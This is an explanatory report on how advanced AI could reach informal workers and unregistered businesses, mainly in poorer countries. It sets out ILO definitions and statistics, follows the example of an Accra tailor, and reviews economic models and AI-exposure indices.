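# How advanced AI automation would reach informal workers and unregistered enterprises

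## Who informal workers are and how AI could reach them

Informal workers hold jobs without legal or social protections such as an enforceable contract, sick pay or pension contributions, and often there is no official record that the job exists. Street vendors, smallholder farmers, maids, minibus drivers and day labourers on building sites are typical. Informal workers make up more than half of the world's workforce and nearly nine in ten workers in the poorest countries. Most work for themselves or in a small, unregistered family business.

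Most studies of AI and jobs are about offices where an employer buys software and the staff either work with it or lose work to it. No employer buys software for a street vendor or a market tailor, so advanced AI (AI that can do much of the cognitive work that people do for pay and, with robots, possibly manual work too) would reach them mostly by other routes.

### What counts as informal

The definitions come from the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, convenes every few years. The first standard, which *Statistical standards on the Informal economy* (Frosch, 2023) dates to 1993, covered only the informal sector, meaning enterprises that belong to a person or household rather than to a separate legal company, that sell at least some of what they produce, and that are small or unregistered. An unregistered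 enterprise is one whose owner has not entered it in the national tax, company or social security records. Many market traders pay the town council a daily fee for their pitch, but the fee alone does not make the stall a registered business.

That standard left out people with unprotected jobs elsewhere, so in 2003 the conference began to classify jobs as well as businesses. Informal employment is work without legal or social protection through the job, in any kind of enterprise or household. The test depends on the kind of worker. For employees, the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, uses wording close to the 2003 guideline. It counts a job as informal if the job falls, "in law or in practice", outside labour law, income tax, social protection or benefits such as paid leave and notice of dismissal. An own-account worker, who is self-employed and has no regular employees,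 has an informal job if the business belongs to the informal sector. The 2003 guideline counted every unpaid family helper as informal. A 2023 resolution brought the standards together and allows a helper to count as formal where the family business is registered and pays into social insurance for them.

Domestic workers show why the 2003 change mattered. A maid in a private home works outside the informal sector because the household that pays her sells nothing, but she is still in informal employment if the household pays no social insurance for her and gives her no paid leave. Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article on ILO figures, reports that 66.5 million of the world's 80 million domestic workers were informal in 2025. The share was 93.3 percent in Africa and more than one in three in Europe and Central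 Asia, the region with the lowest rate.

If the owner of a registered shop pays an assistant in cash, off the books, the assistant's job is informal, although the shop belongs to the formal sector and the owner's job is formal. This is true even where labour law covers shop assistants, because a law that the employer ignores gives no protection in practice.

A driver on a ride-hailing app is harder to classify. The platform (a company whose software matches workers with customers and usually sets prices, ratings and commission) is generally a registered business, but it usually treats the driver as an independent contractor. Under the 2003 guideline, the driver's status depended on that legal label. Drivers classed as employees were informal if the company provided no cover, and those classed as self-employed were informal if their one-person business was unregistered. Statisticians have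 since added a category, the dependent contractor, for people who work under a commercial contract but rely on another firm for their customers or their pay. WIEGO's *Informal Economy Statistics*, a guide from a research network on informal work, lists dependent contractors as dependent workers, alongside employees. Under the 2023 resolution, dependent contractors need both registration and real access to protection to count as formal, so a driver with a tax number but no accident cover would still be informal.

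In June 2026 ILO members adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work, including on social security and management by algorithm. It applies regardless of legal employment status, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), so a driver could in principle become formal without becoming an employee. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification is slow. The ILO's convention on domestic workers dates from 2011, and 40 countries have ratified it.

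### How many, and where

Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reports an ILO forecast of about 2.1 billion informal workers in 2026. The article places them "in the informal sector", a common mistake, but the number fits all informal employment. The 80 million domestic workers are about 2.2 percent of world employment, which implies some 3.6 billion workers. The ILO estimates that 57.9 percent of workers are in informal employment, or about 2.1 billion people.

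According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), the world share of informal employment fell gradually from 2005 to 2019 and has since stalled. It was 57.4 percent in 2015, and the ILO projects no change for 2026. Regional shares for 2025 vary widely.

| Region | Workers in informal employment, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 87.6% |
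| Central and Southern Asia | 83.9% |
| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 77.2% |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 53.9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 51.2% |
| Western Asia and Northern Africa | 48.2% |
| Northern America and Europe | 8.1% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 1.4% |

The informal share of employment varies widely within regions. It is 85.6 percent in Southern Asia, for example, but 40.4 percent in Central Asia. Countries on the same continent can differ just as much. *AI Strategies and the Informal Economy* (Alayande) puts the informal sector's share of employment at 93 percent in Nigeria, 84 percent in Kenya and 21 percent in South Africa.

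The ILO's *Informal employment by sex* (2023), an older set of modelled estimates, gives the number of informal workers by national income. Its estimate for 2024 is 2,028 million worldwide, of whom about three in five live in lower-middle-income countries (1,008 million) or low-income countries (235 million). The world total has grown by about a third of a billion since 2004, when it was 1,693 million, although the share of workers who are informal has edged down.

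All these figures need some care, and not only because official surveys miss some workers. Our World in Data warns in *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) that series using the older and newer definitions are not fully comparable. The main difference is that the older definition counts people who grow food mainly for their own family as informally employed, while the newer one does not count them as employed.

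According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI, almost 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. Most of the people in these small businesses work in farming, retail or hospitality. Small businesses are not always informal (a dentist with a private practice is self-employed too), but in poor countries small size and informality overlap heavily, for reasons that economists dispute.

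### Why AI mostly arrives from outside

In a company, a manager decides whether to buy an AI system, and the people whose tasks it takes over have little say. An own-account worker makes that decision herself. A tailor will pay for a tool that lets her sew more or charge more, but has no reason to buy one that leaves her idle. Displacement, the loss of work to automation, therefore usually starts with her customers, her competitors or a platform. Informal employees, however, can be displaced by their own employer. A shop owner could replace an off-the-books assistant with a self-service kiosk and would owe no severance pay.

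There is little evidence on how much the smallest businesses use AI directly. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with five or more workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and found that about 20 percent had recently used an AI chatbot in their operations, compared with 34 percent in the United States. Among the firms with 5 to 19 workers, the figure was 17 percent. The survey excluded unregistered businesses, and market stalls and family farms were too small to qualify. In Nigeria, however, 21 percent of firms that keep mostly handwritten records use some form of AI, usually a chatbot on a phone, which suggests that paper-based businesses can adopt AI quickly.

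### What AI can do in late 2026

AI is much more capable at computer work than at physical work. The leading systems write working software, draft and translate text, interpret photographs and hold spoken conversations. When they run as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, they can complete whole pieces of office work.

Humanoid robots are spreading fast from a tiny base. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, notes that most are still in laboratories and showrooms. Commercial plans remain cautious. The logistics company GXO intends to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and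 Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The Bloomberg columnist Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, writes that makers still have to lower costs and improve dexterity. Even if every humanoid from that record quarter went to low-income and lower-middle-income countries, there would be one for roughly every 75,000 informal workers.

Chatbots and robots differ in cost as much as in ability. One more user of a chatbot costs its maker very little, so software can spread to anyone with a suitable phone within months. Someone has to build, ship, power and repair each robot, and it has to cost less than the person it replaces. That is difficult where wages are very low, and Lennon reports that nearly 300 million workers live on less than $3 a day. Robots therefore make commercial sense first where wages are high. They would affect most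 informal workers through cheaper goods from automated factories well before one appeared in a village workshop.

Some face-to-face workers, such as a letter-writer outside a courthouse or a broker who knows which trader has onions, sell information, and a phone can already supply much of it. Others, such as hairdressers and porters, do physical work in a particular place, which software alone cannot do.

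The World Bank has two scenarios for exposure, the share of work that AI could do or speed up whether or not anyone uses it. In the moderate scenario, which its economists think more likely, 2.5 percent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and a quarter of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed by 2035. In the advanced scenario, breakthroughs in robotics raise the yearly rate to 10 percent, and more than half of employment is exposed, including many farming and factory jobs. Both yearly rates are assumptions, and neither scenario accounts for whether a machine would cost less than hiring a farmhand.

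### One tailor, four channels

A tailor in Accra might work alone with one sewing machine in a rented market stall, taking orders by phone for her unregistered business. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is reshaping the future of informal work* includes a similar tailor in the city. AI could reach such a tailor by replacing her labour, through platforms, through tools on her phone and through prices.

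Substitution means AI taking over tasks or whole jobs, and little of it would happen at an informal tailor's stall. Software can draft a pattern from measurements or show a customer the same dress in ten colours, but the tailor will still do the cutting, sewing and fitting until a robot can handle limp cloth cheaply. The loss of formal jobs elsewhere in the city would affect her more. If banks and call centres need fewer clerks, she loses some of the customers who order office clothes and wedding outfits. Some of those clerks, without unemployment insurance, will look for other work, and tailoring is fairly cheap to start with a second-hand sewing machine. She would then share a smaller market with more tailors.

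Platforms would change how she finds customers. Suppose a company launches an app for made-to-measure clothes. The World Economic Forum article describes a hopeful version, in which software matches workers to jobs by availability, distance and ratings, image recognition checks the quality of past work, and workers build up a record that new clients can trust. It is an opinion piece that offers examples rather than measurements. The app could also set her price, take a commission and rank her lower after one bad review. The effect on her would depend largely on whether she could still get enough work without it.

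The tailor decides which AI tools to use on her own phone. A chatbot can work out a quote, answer a customer in a language she does not write, or produce an advertisement. Alayande reports that informal workers do use AI for simple accounting, branding and social media posts, though on a limited scale. For now, Alayande sees more promise in services that support the work, such as loans based on alternative records instead of a bank history. The tailor would need a smartphone, affordable data and, ideally, a tool that understands speech in her own language. However well the tool is designed, competition will pass part of the gain on to customers if every tailor in the market has the same one.

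AI would affect her through prices even if she never used it. She buys cloth, thread, electricity, transport and her children's schooling, and she gains wherever AI makes those cheaper or better. Some may become more expensive. The World Bank notes that new data centres are already affecting energy demand and prices in countries such as Brazil, India and Malaysia. Cheaper factory clothes would also lower what she can charge.

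Productivity growth elsewhere in the economy could help the tailor by raising the price of a hand-fitted dress. Services that machines cannot speed up tend to become relatively expensive during such growth, because their wages have to keep pace with wages elsewhere. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. It depends on tailors having better-paid work to leave for. If former clerks are taking up sewing and competing with her, wages elsewhere won't push hers up, and the price of the dress is more likely to fall.

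## Economic models of AI and informal work

Why people work informally partly determines whether former clerks would crowd into tailoring and how much that would reduce existing tailors' earnings. Economists have debated the reasons for informal work since the 1950s, and their explanations imply different effects from a fall in formal hiring.

### Why people work informally

In 1954 the development economist Arthur Lewis described poor countries as having a small modern sector beside a large reserve of people in farming, petty trade and domestic service, many of whom added little to output. Modern firms could hire from this reserve at a low, steady wage until it ran out. If AI lets those firms grow without hiring, the reserve stops shrinking. People who lose formal jobs also join it, and more people then share the same small amount of business.

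Harris and Todaro, and later Fields, added a formal wage that does not fall when labour is plentiful. People who cannot get a job at that wage end up unemployed or in informal work, according to *Informality*, a research review by Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025). On this view, a cut in formal hiring would leave formal pay largely unchanged and push informal earnings down.

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued that many informal businesses are capable firms that the state keeps out of the formal economy through costly registration and regulation. If so, a laid-off clerk who opened a workshop might become an employer, and the obvious response to lost formal jobs would be to make registration cheap.

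William Maloney, who studied Latin American labour markets, argued that many self-employed people prefer informal work to the formal jobs open to them. Flexible hours are one reason. Ulyssea and colleagues cite a Chilean study in which the birth of a first child raised the informality rate among women by 38 percent and had no effect on the rate among men. People who chose informal work are not waiting for a formal vacancy, so a hiring freeze at banks would affect them only through their customers and competitors. Clerks who turned to informal work because of the freeze would be doing it against their will.

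La Porta and Shleifer (2014), in *Informality and Development*, found that most informal firms are too unproductive to thrive in the formal sector, that few ever become formal, and that many survive for decades without growing. In their account, informality shrinks because the formal economy grows and comes to dominate. This helps informal workers only if formal growth creates jobs. If AI let formal firms take over a market with very few staff, informal sellers would lose their trade and have no better work to move to.

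These accounts can all be true of different people. *Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018) combines the main ones in a model and uses Brazilian data to estimate how common each kind of firm is. About 9 percent of informal firms fitted de Soto's description. Another 42 percent could have survived as formal firms but made more money by avoiding taxes and rules. The remaining 49 percent were too unproductive to become formal. The paper also separates unregistered firms from registered firms that hire off the books, and finds that these two kinds of informality need not rise and fall together. A registered shop under pressure from rivals that use AI might keep its assistants but stop declaring them, which would raise informal employment without adding any unregistered businesses.

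### The informal sector as a buffer

Many economists treat the informal sector as a buffer that takes in people who lose formal work. Some displaced workers turn to it after trade shocks, but not in every case. *La larga sombra de la informalidad* (2021), a book on informality in developing countries, found that informal output rises and falls with formal output and that informal employment does not increase during recessions. The informal share of employment can still rise in a recession because formal jobs disappear.

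Informal work is a poor substitute for a lost job, even where it keeps people out of unemployment. In *Trade and Domestic Distortions*, Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy with a large informal sector. They confirmed that informality limits the rise in unemployment when demand for labour falls, but found that it can also make the loss of real income worse, because more of the economy's resources end up in less productive firms. An earlier version of the work, as described by Ulyssea and colleagues, found that stricter enforcement would make people better off overall, even with more unemployment.

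A recession is an imperfect guide to AI because AI could let formal firms sell more while employing fewer people. In a recession, formal firms both sell less and employ fewer people, so an informal tailor gains competitors while her customers get poorer. With AI, total income might rise, and people might spend some of it on made-to-measure dresses.

### A model with formal and informal work

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, simulate this case for a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal. Formal firms produce goods for the world market with machinery, formal workers and AI, which they import and pay for every quarter. Informal businesses sell only at home and use nothing but labour. Their output is

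Y = A × L^0.65

where L is hours of informal work and A is productivity. The exponent builds in diminishing returns: doubling the hours raises output by only 57 percent.

People move freely between the two kinds of work, so an hour pays the same wage in both. In informal work that wage is the value of what the last hour adds:

W = p × 0.65 × A × L^−0.35

Here p is the price of informal goods relative to formal ones, and it depends on how much of each kind households consume:

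p is proportional to (formal consumption ÷ informal consumption)^(1/0.95)

The 0.95 is a demand elasticity. If the price of informal goods rises 1 percent relative to that of formal goods, households buy 0.95 percent less of them relative to formal goods. A single household represents the whole population, doing all the work, owning all the firms and doing all the spending.

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change, matters most in the formal sector. If the price of AI falls 1 percent relative to wages, firms use 1.5 percent more AI per worker at an elasticity of 1.5, and 0.8 percent more at 0.8. As AI gets cheaper, its share of firms' combined spending on AI and labour rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Firms also expand when AI gets cheaper, which increases their demand for workers.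 Formal employment falls only if the substitution of AI for workers outweighs this expansion.

Montes-Rojas and colleagues cut the price of AI by 1 percent and added up the changes over the next 20 quarters.

| | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |
| External debt | −0.1 | −0.2 |

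The units are thousandths of a deviation from the starting point, so the table is useful for direction and relative size, not as a forecast. At 1.5, cheaper AI pushes people out of formal work, and informal employment grows at least five times as much as formal employment shrinks. Since the two sectors start out the same size, most of the extra informal hours must come from people working longer at a higher wage, and only a small part from displaced formal workers.

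Formal employment switches from rising to falling when the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers reaches about 1.35. A simpler model would put the switch at 1, but cheaper AI also encourages firms to buy machinery, which makes formal workers more productive. The threshold also depends on how easily households swap between formal and informal goods. If they swap easily (a demand elasticity of 1.5), it rises to about 1.88. If they want the two in fairly fixed proportions (0.44), formal employment drops at once, even when AI and workers complement each other, because the extra demand for informal services pulls people out of formal jobs.

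Nobody has directly estimated how easily AI replaces formal workers in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues infer a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6 from studies of which occupations are exposed to AI. The switching point of 1.35 falls within that range, so we cannot tell from their model whether cheaper AI would create or destroy formal jobs in the region.

### Why wages rise while formal jobs disappear

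The surprising rise in real wages at an elasticity of 1.5 follows from the model's assumptions. Formal goods sell at a world price, machinery has to earn the same return as before in the long run, and competition leaves formal firms no lasting profit. When AI gets cheaper, the cost of making a formal product drops below its price, and firms expand until some other input becomes more expensive. Labour is the only input whose price can rise, so the wage goes up whether AI replaces workers or complements them, although firms may want fewer workers at the higher wage.

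Informal workers share in the rise because people can move between sectors and because a richer household bids up the price of informal goods. At both elasticities, more people do informal work and they earn more.

This requires foreign customers who will buy any amount of the country's exports at an unchanged price. That may be true for one small country. If dozens of countries used the same AI to expand the same export industries, prices would fall, and much of the gain would go to foreign buyers instead of local workers.

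### A worked example

In the informal half of the model, suppose informal hours rise by 10 percent while formal consumption stays the same.

Diminishing returns reduce output per hour. If prices stay the same, hourly earnings fall by 3.3 percent, to 1.1^−0.35 ≈ 0.967 of their previous level.

Informal output rises by 6.4 percent (1.1^0.65 = 1.064), and households will buy the extra only if it is cheaper, so the relative price of informal goods falls by 6.3 percent (1.064^(−1/0.95) = 0.937). Output per hour falls to 0.967 of its earlier level, so earnings per hour, measured in formal goods, fall by 9.4 percent (0.967 × 0.937 = 0.906). Customers spend almost exactly as much on informal goods as before, but that money is spread over 10 percent more hours of work.

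Informal workers buy from one another, so their cost of living also falls. If informal goods make up about 60 percent of household spending, close to the weight Montes-Rojas and colleagues use, the real loss is nearer 6 percent.

Formal consumption would have to rise by about 9.8 percent to return informal earnings to their starting level. Richer customers would then pay enough extra for haircuts and hand-sewn dresses to offset the crowding in informal work. In the simulation, cheaper AI raises formal consumption by that much. In practice, an informal tailor's earnings would depend on whether formal income grows enough and whether the people who receive it buy from her.

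The demand elasticity matters a good deal. At 0.44, the same 10 percent rise in hours cuts earnings by about 16 percent, and at 1.5 by about 7 percent. The tailor loses less from new competition if customers readily buy more hand-sewn clothes when they get cheaper. (Later studies of competition from larger firms measure price effects like these directly.)

### How far the assumptions hold

Informal businesses account for almost none of today's AI use when it is measured by value. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses records of AI use around the world to estimate the working time it saves. In developing economies, a small group of professionals accounts for virtually all of the value. This may change, since the World Bank found in Nigeria that even firms that keep handwritten records can take up chatbots.

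Suppose a tool spread and made every informal worker 10 percent more productive, while hours and formal consumption stayed the same. By a rough estimate from the same equations, informal goods would become so much cheaper that earnings measured in formal goods would fall by about 0.5 percent. Workers would still be some 6 percent better off in real terms, because they also buy the cheaper informal goods. But a phone, a sewing machine or imported fertiliser would be no easier to afford. When Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulate a rise in informal productivity, the prices of informal goods and the wage both fall, though employment grows in both sectors.

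**Free movement between formal and informal work.** The average informal employee would give up 18.7 percent of earnings to have the same job made formal, mostly for the stability and better job prospects, according to an estimate by Finamor that Ulyssea and colleagues cite. Nobody would give up earnings to switch if people could move freely and found an hour in either job equally attractive. Formal wages are also slow to adjust. When Venezuelan refugees arrived in Colombia, informal wages fell sharply, while formal wages held steady and the formal sector lost jobs. If formal wages were similarly slow to adjust after an AI shock, the rise in wages would reach informal workers late, if at all.

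Moving from informal to formal work does get easier with time. Imbert and Ulyssea (2024), in *Rural Migrants and Urban Informality*, found that migration from the countryside lowered informality in Brazilian cities over a decade and increased the number of formal firms and jobs, whereas earlier studies had found that it raised informality in the short run. They attribute the difference to formal wages, which take years to adjust. It is unclear whether AI would have the same long-run effect. The Brazilian firms grew because wages had fallen, and a firm with good AI has less reason to hire more workers when wages fall.

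The model has a single household, in which the displaced clerk, the tailor and the owner of the bank pool their income. They gain or lose together, so all of them benefit when the bank's profits rise. In a real city, the owner may spend those profits on a foreign car, and the 9.8 percent rise in formal consumption would then do little for the tailor. Montes-Rojas and colleagues say they cannot tell who wins and who loses, and they propose a version in which informal households have no savings.

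The paper's breakdown of the overall gain by source of income should be treated with caution. At an elasticity of 0.8, it shows a negative contribution from informal labour income. But informal hours and the wage both rise in the same simulation, so informal labour income must rise too.

The simulated price cut is 1 percent and wears off, with about half of it gone after seven quarters. The method is accurate only near the starting point, where AI is a minor cost for formal firms. Actual prices have fallen much more. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments that models process) in under two years.

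Advanced AI would also change what firms can do with the technology, not just its price. In one experiment, Montes-Rojas and colleagues make AI more important in formal production while holding its price constant. Formal employment, output and wages all fall for a time, at either elasticity. Informal employment falls too, because customers have less to spend, so informal work does not absorb people who lose formal jobs. The researchers attribute these falls to the cost of reorganising production in firms that start with little AI, so the result may apply more to the transition than to the long run.

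### Far-reaching automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as machines become able to do increasingly complex tasks. The end point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), when AI can do every task a person can. Until then, automation takes tasks away from people, while investment in more machinery and buildings raises the value of the tasks they still do. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if it is complete. They can also fall well before that point if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many people for the remaining tasks.

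Wages could fall sooner in a country that imports AI than in the country that makes it, because the tasks are automated at home while much of the new investment goes into data centres abroad. Korinek and Suh add that the fixed supply of resources such as land may deepen the fall in wages. By that logic, smallholders who own their plots would have some protection, because their land would gain value as their labour lost it, but farmhands who own no land would have none.

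The short survey in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) stresses that results in this literature vary widely with the assumptions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the AI company Anthropic published to explore different speeds of change, employment moves from office work into other occupations, and wages there grow faster than they would without AI. If that held in Accra, former clerks would not lower tailors' earnings. This result differs from others partly because of scope, since people in these scenarios still have plenty of other work to go to.

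### Paying for imported AI

Levy Yeyati's model comes closest to describing a developing country that buys its AI from abroad. In the model, exporting firms and local services such as accounting and customer support can use foreign AI agents. Workers displaced by the agents move into the remaining activities, which need people, as long as customers can pay them. These activities include personal services, household work, construction, schools and hospitals, so they only partly overlap with informal work.

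A country must pay for foreign AI agents in foreign currency, which it earns by exporting. An exporter that adopts the agents can expand and earn more foreign currency, while a local accountant who adopts them serves the same local clients and sends part of the fees abroad.

Putting Levy Yeyati's 2014 figures for Brazil through the equations gives a sense of scale. If agents did half the tasks in both exporting industries and local services, Brazil's output of tradable goods and services would have to rise by about 75 percent to keep national income constant, and more than double to keep wages from falling. If wages were flexible enough to keep everyone employed, human-only activities would rise from about 30 percent of paid hours to about 37 percent. Exporters would expand enough to protect wages if export prices held and agents cost less than about a third as much as the people they replaced.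 Cheap AI could make that possible, but only if the supplier passes the saving on.

In the model, the price of an agent lies between what it costs to run and what a person would cost to do the same work, depending on the supplier's bargaining power. If wages have already fallen as low as people will accept, and suppliers keep more than about 15 percent of the saving, further use of agents in Brazil's local services lowers the country's output net of imported AI, however cheap the AI is to run. The threshold for Brazil's exporting industries is about 66 percent. In Mexico, it is about 17 percent for local services and about 45 percent for exporting industries.

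Where most work is informal, it is hard to say how low wages can fall before people stop working. Someone without savings or unemployment insurance can rarely afford to turn work down. In such a country, the labour market would probably adjust mainly through lower earnings, and employment might stay high while a porter's daily takings shrank.

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes a "double harm" that could follow. Cheap AI first cuts the real wages of the workers it displaces, and when the supplier later raises its price, those workers lose again as customers. How much a supplier can charge depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere, since firms can go back to hiring people. Levy Yeyati adds that going back gets harder once local staff have lost the skills, so suppliers can ask for more when contracts are renewed. Competition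 between suppliers would limit these price increases, and the steep fall in AI prices so far suggests that competition has been strong.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) worry that AI could undermine the way developing countries have gained over the past half century, by selling goods made with cheap labour and natural resources. AI tends to save on both, and its profits tend to go to a few firms in rich countries. For informal workers, this would close off the route out of informality described by Lewis and by La Porta and Shleifer, which depends on growing formal industries that need workers.

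Low wages would slow some of this automation, because robots make commercial sense first where wages are high. The *Catchup growth technical note* from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, attributes both a lag and a later takeoff in growth to falling machine costs. The size of the takeoff depends on investment and on whether land, energy or materials run short. Automation of physical work would lag longest, so a bank clerk in Accra could lose her job to software long before a machine could compete with a tailor.

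## Estimates of which informal jobs AI could do

Economists use exposure indices to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. A bank clerk, for example, scores higher than a tailor. A country's total depends on how many people do each job, so it is low in poor countries, where few people work in offices.

### How the ILO built its index

In 2025 the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute published an index of exposure to generative AI, which produces text, images and code. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) starts from Poland's official list of occupations because that list describes 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as the international classification.

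In one survey, 1,640 people working in Poland rated a sample of 2,861 tasks from 0, meaning that AI cannot automate the task, to 1, meaning that AI can do it without a person. Respondents rated tasks from their own broad occupational group, but for 91.5 percent of the tasks they did not report doing anything similar in their own job. Labour market specialists then checked 608 of the scores. They cut welding from the workers' average of 0.43 to 0.05 because it is physical work, and raised drawing up a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64.

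Two AI models weighed the workers' scores against the specialists' and proposed final scores, first for those 608 tasks and then for the rest of the sample. An AI model then rated the 3,265 tasks in the international classification, using the final scores as examples. The team checked 364 of these ratings by hand, mostly because they had changed sharply since an earlier index in 2023.

An occupation's score, μ, is the average of its task scores. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the task scores are spread. Together, μ and σ determine which of six categories the occupation falls into.

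| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (highest exposure) | μ at least 0.6, and μ − σ at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | μ from 0.5 to just under 0.6 |
| Gradient 2 | μ from 0.4 to just under 0.5, and μ + σ at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | μ below 0.4, and μ + σ at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | μ below 0.5, and μ + σ above 0.4 |
| Not exposed | everything else |

The last step is to count the workers in each gradient. If 3 percent of a country's workers are data entry clerks and 40 percent are farmers, the clerks add 3 percentage points to the share in Gradient 4 and the farmers add nothing, because no farming occupation reaches any of the four gradients. Worldwide, 24 percent of workers are in one of the gradients, and 3.3 percent are in Gradient 4. The share in any gradient is 34 percent in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones.

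### A clerk and a street vendor

General office clerks score 0.60 with a spread of 0.10. Subtracting the spread gives exactly 0.50, so they only just qualify for Gradient 4.

A street vendor who sells phone cases might buy stock, carry it, set it out, call to passers-by and take payment. Illustrative scores of 0.25, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.30 for these tasks average 0.22, with a spread of 0.08. The sum of the average and the spread, 0.30, is below the 0.4 needed for even minimal exposure. Street vendors are also on neither the exposed nor the minimal list in the ILO's actual classification. Singulariki's *Street Vendors (excluding Food)*, a web page that republishes the ILO scores, places them at the 34th percentile of 427 occupations.

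If the same vendor rents a fixed stall, she is counted in a different occupation and classed as "exposed". Stall and market salespersons score 0.35 with a spread of 0.17, just enough to put them in Gradient 1. A stallholder's official tasks probably include more record-keeping, but in practice she may do much the same work as before. A national total of exposed jobs can therefore depend on how survey clerks record thousands of market traders.

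| Occupation | Average | Spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.70 | 0.03 | Gradient 4 |
| General office clerks | 0.60 | 0.10 | Gradient 4 |
| Scribes and related workers | 0.58 | 0.08 | Gradient 3 |
| Shopkeepers | 0.43 | 0.10 | Gradient 2 |
| Messengers, package deliverers and luggage porters | 0.37 | 0.19 | Gradient 1 |
| Stall and market salespersons | 0.35 | 0.17 | Gradient 1 |
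| Car, taxi and van drivers | 0.28 | 0.23 | Gradient 1 |
| Motorcycle drivers | 0.25 | 0.17 | Minimal exposure |

Scribes, who include letter-writers outside courthouses, score almost as high as office clerks. Most of the other informal jobs in the table are near a category boundary. Taxi drivers pass the threshold for Gradient 1 by only 0.01, and would miss it if their task scores varied less. Every task has equal weight in a job's score, so ten minutes of bookkeeping counts as much as a whole day of selling.

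### Jobs at risk and jobs that could gain

According to the World Bank (2026), generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries.

These figures build on the ILO categories, counting Gradients 3 and 4 as at risk and Gradients 1 and 2 as likely to gain. The reasoning is that if AI can do only some of a worker's tasks, the worker keeps the job and gets more done. Some evidence from the United States supports this. Hampole and colleagues found that demand for labour fell as workers' average exposure to AI rose, but increased where exposure varied more between tasks.

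For informal work, the second group should be read sceptically, because it includes taxi drivers, whom driverless cars could replace, and market traders whose sales might not change. Nobody measured how much more any of these people could sell or earn.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, reach a less hopeful result by a different method. They had a language model judge whether current technology of any kind could feasibly take over part of the work in each of 18,797 tasks, under local conditions in each of 124 economies. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In every country, tasks where technology would only replace labour outnumber those where it would only assist. In about half of the exposed tasks, it could do either.

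The World Bank infers a gain from the mix of tasks in a job, whereas Garg and colleagues judge each task separately and include ordinary software and machinery. Neither approach measures what happens to workers. In low-income countries, simple rule-based systems account for more than half of the exposed tasks, and AI is central to only about a third. Stock-keeping software could therefore displace a shop's off-the-books assistant without any AI.

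### The same job in a poorer country

An accountant in Ghana and an accountant in Japan get the same score on the ILO index of AI exposure, although they may do very different work. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) first applies the index to 135 countries, which have 67 percent of the world's workers but do not include China, and then tests how far it overstates exposure in the poorer countries.

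The study used surveys from 46 countries that ask people what they do at work. For each occupation, it measured computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analysis (such as reading reports and solving problems) and non-routine dealings with people. It estimated how these four measures relate to the ILO scores across all the countries, then used that relationship to predict a new score for each occupation in each country from what its workers there do. Averaging the new scores, weighted by employment, gave an adjusted figure for each country.

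Exposure rises much more steeply with national income after adjusting for the tasks workers do in each country. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka drop well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore move up. Workers in poorer countries do more manual and routine work even in occupations that score highly, so an index based on job titles overstates what generative AI could do there.

The direction of the adjustment is convincing, but its size is uncertain. Most of the data for developing countries come from surveys of city residents between 2012 and 2016, and the analysis leaves out skilled farm workers. The other task measures for those countries are estimated from answers about computer use at work, so a market trader who runs her business from a phone would look less exposed than she is. Gmyrek and colleagues did not sort the adjusted occupations back into gradients, so the World Bank's figures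 of 4.5 and 16.2 percent have no adjusted equivalents.

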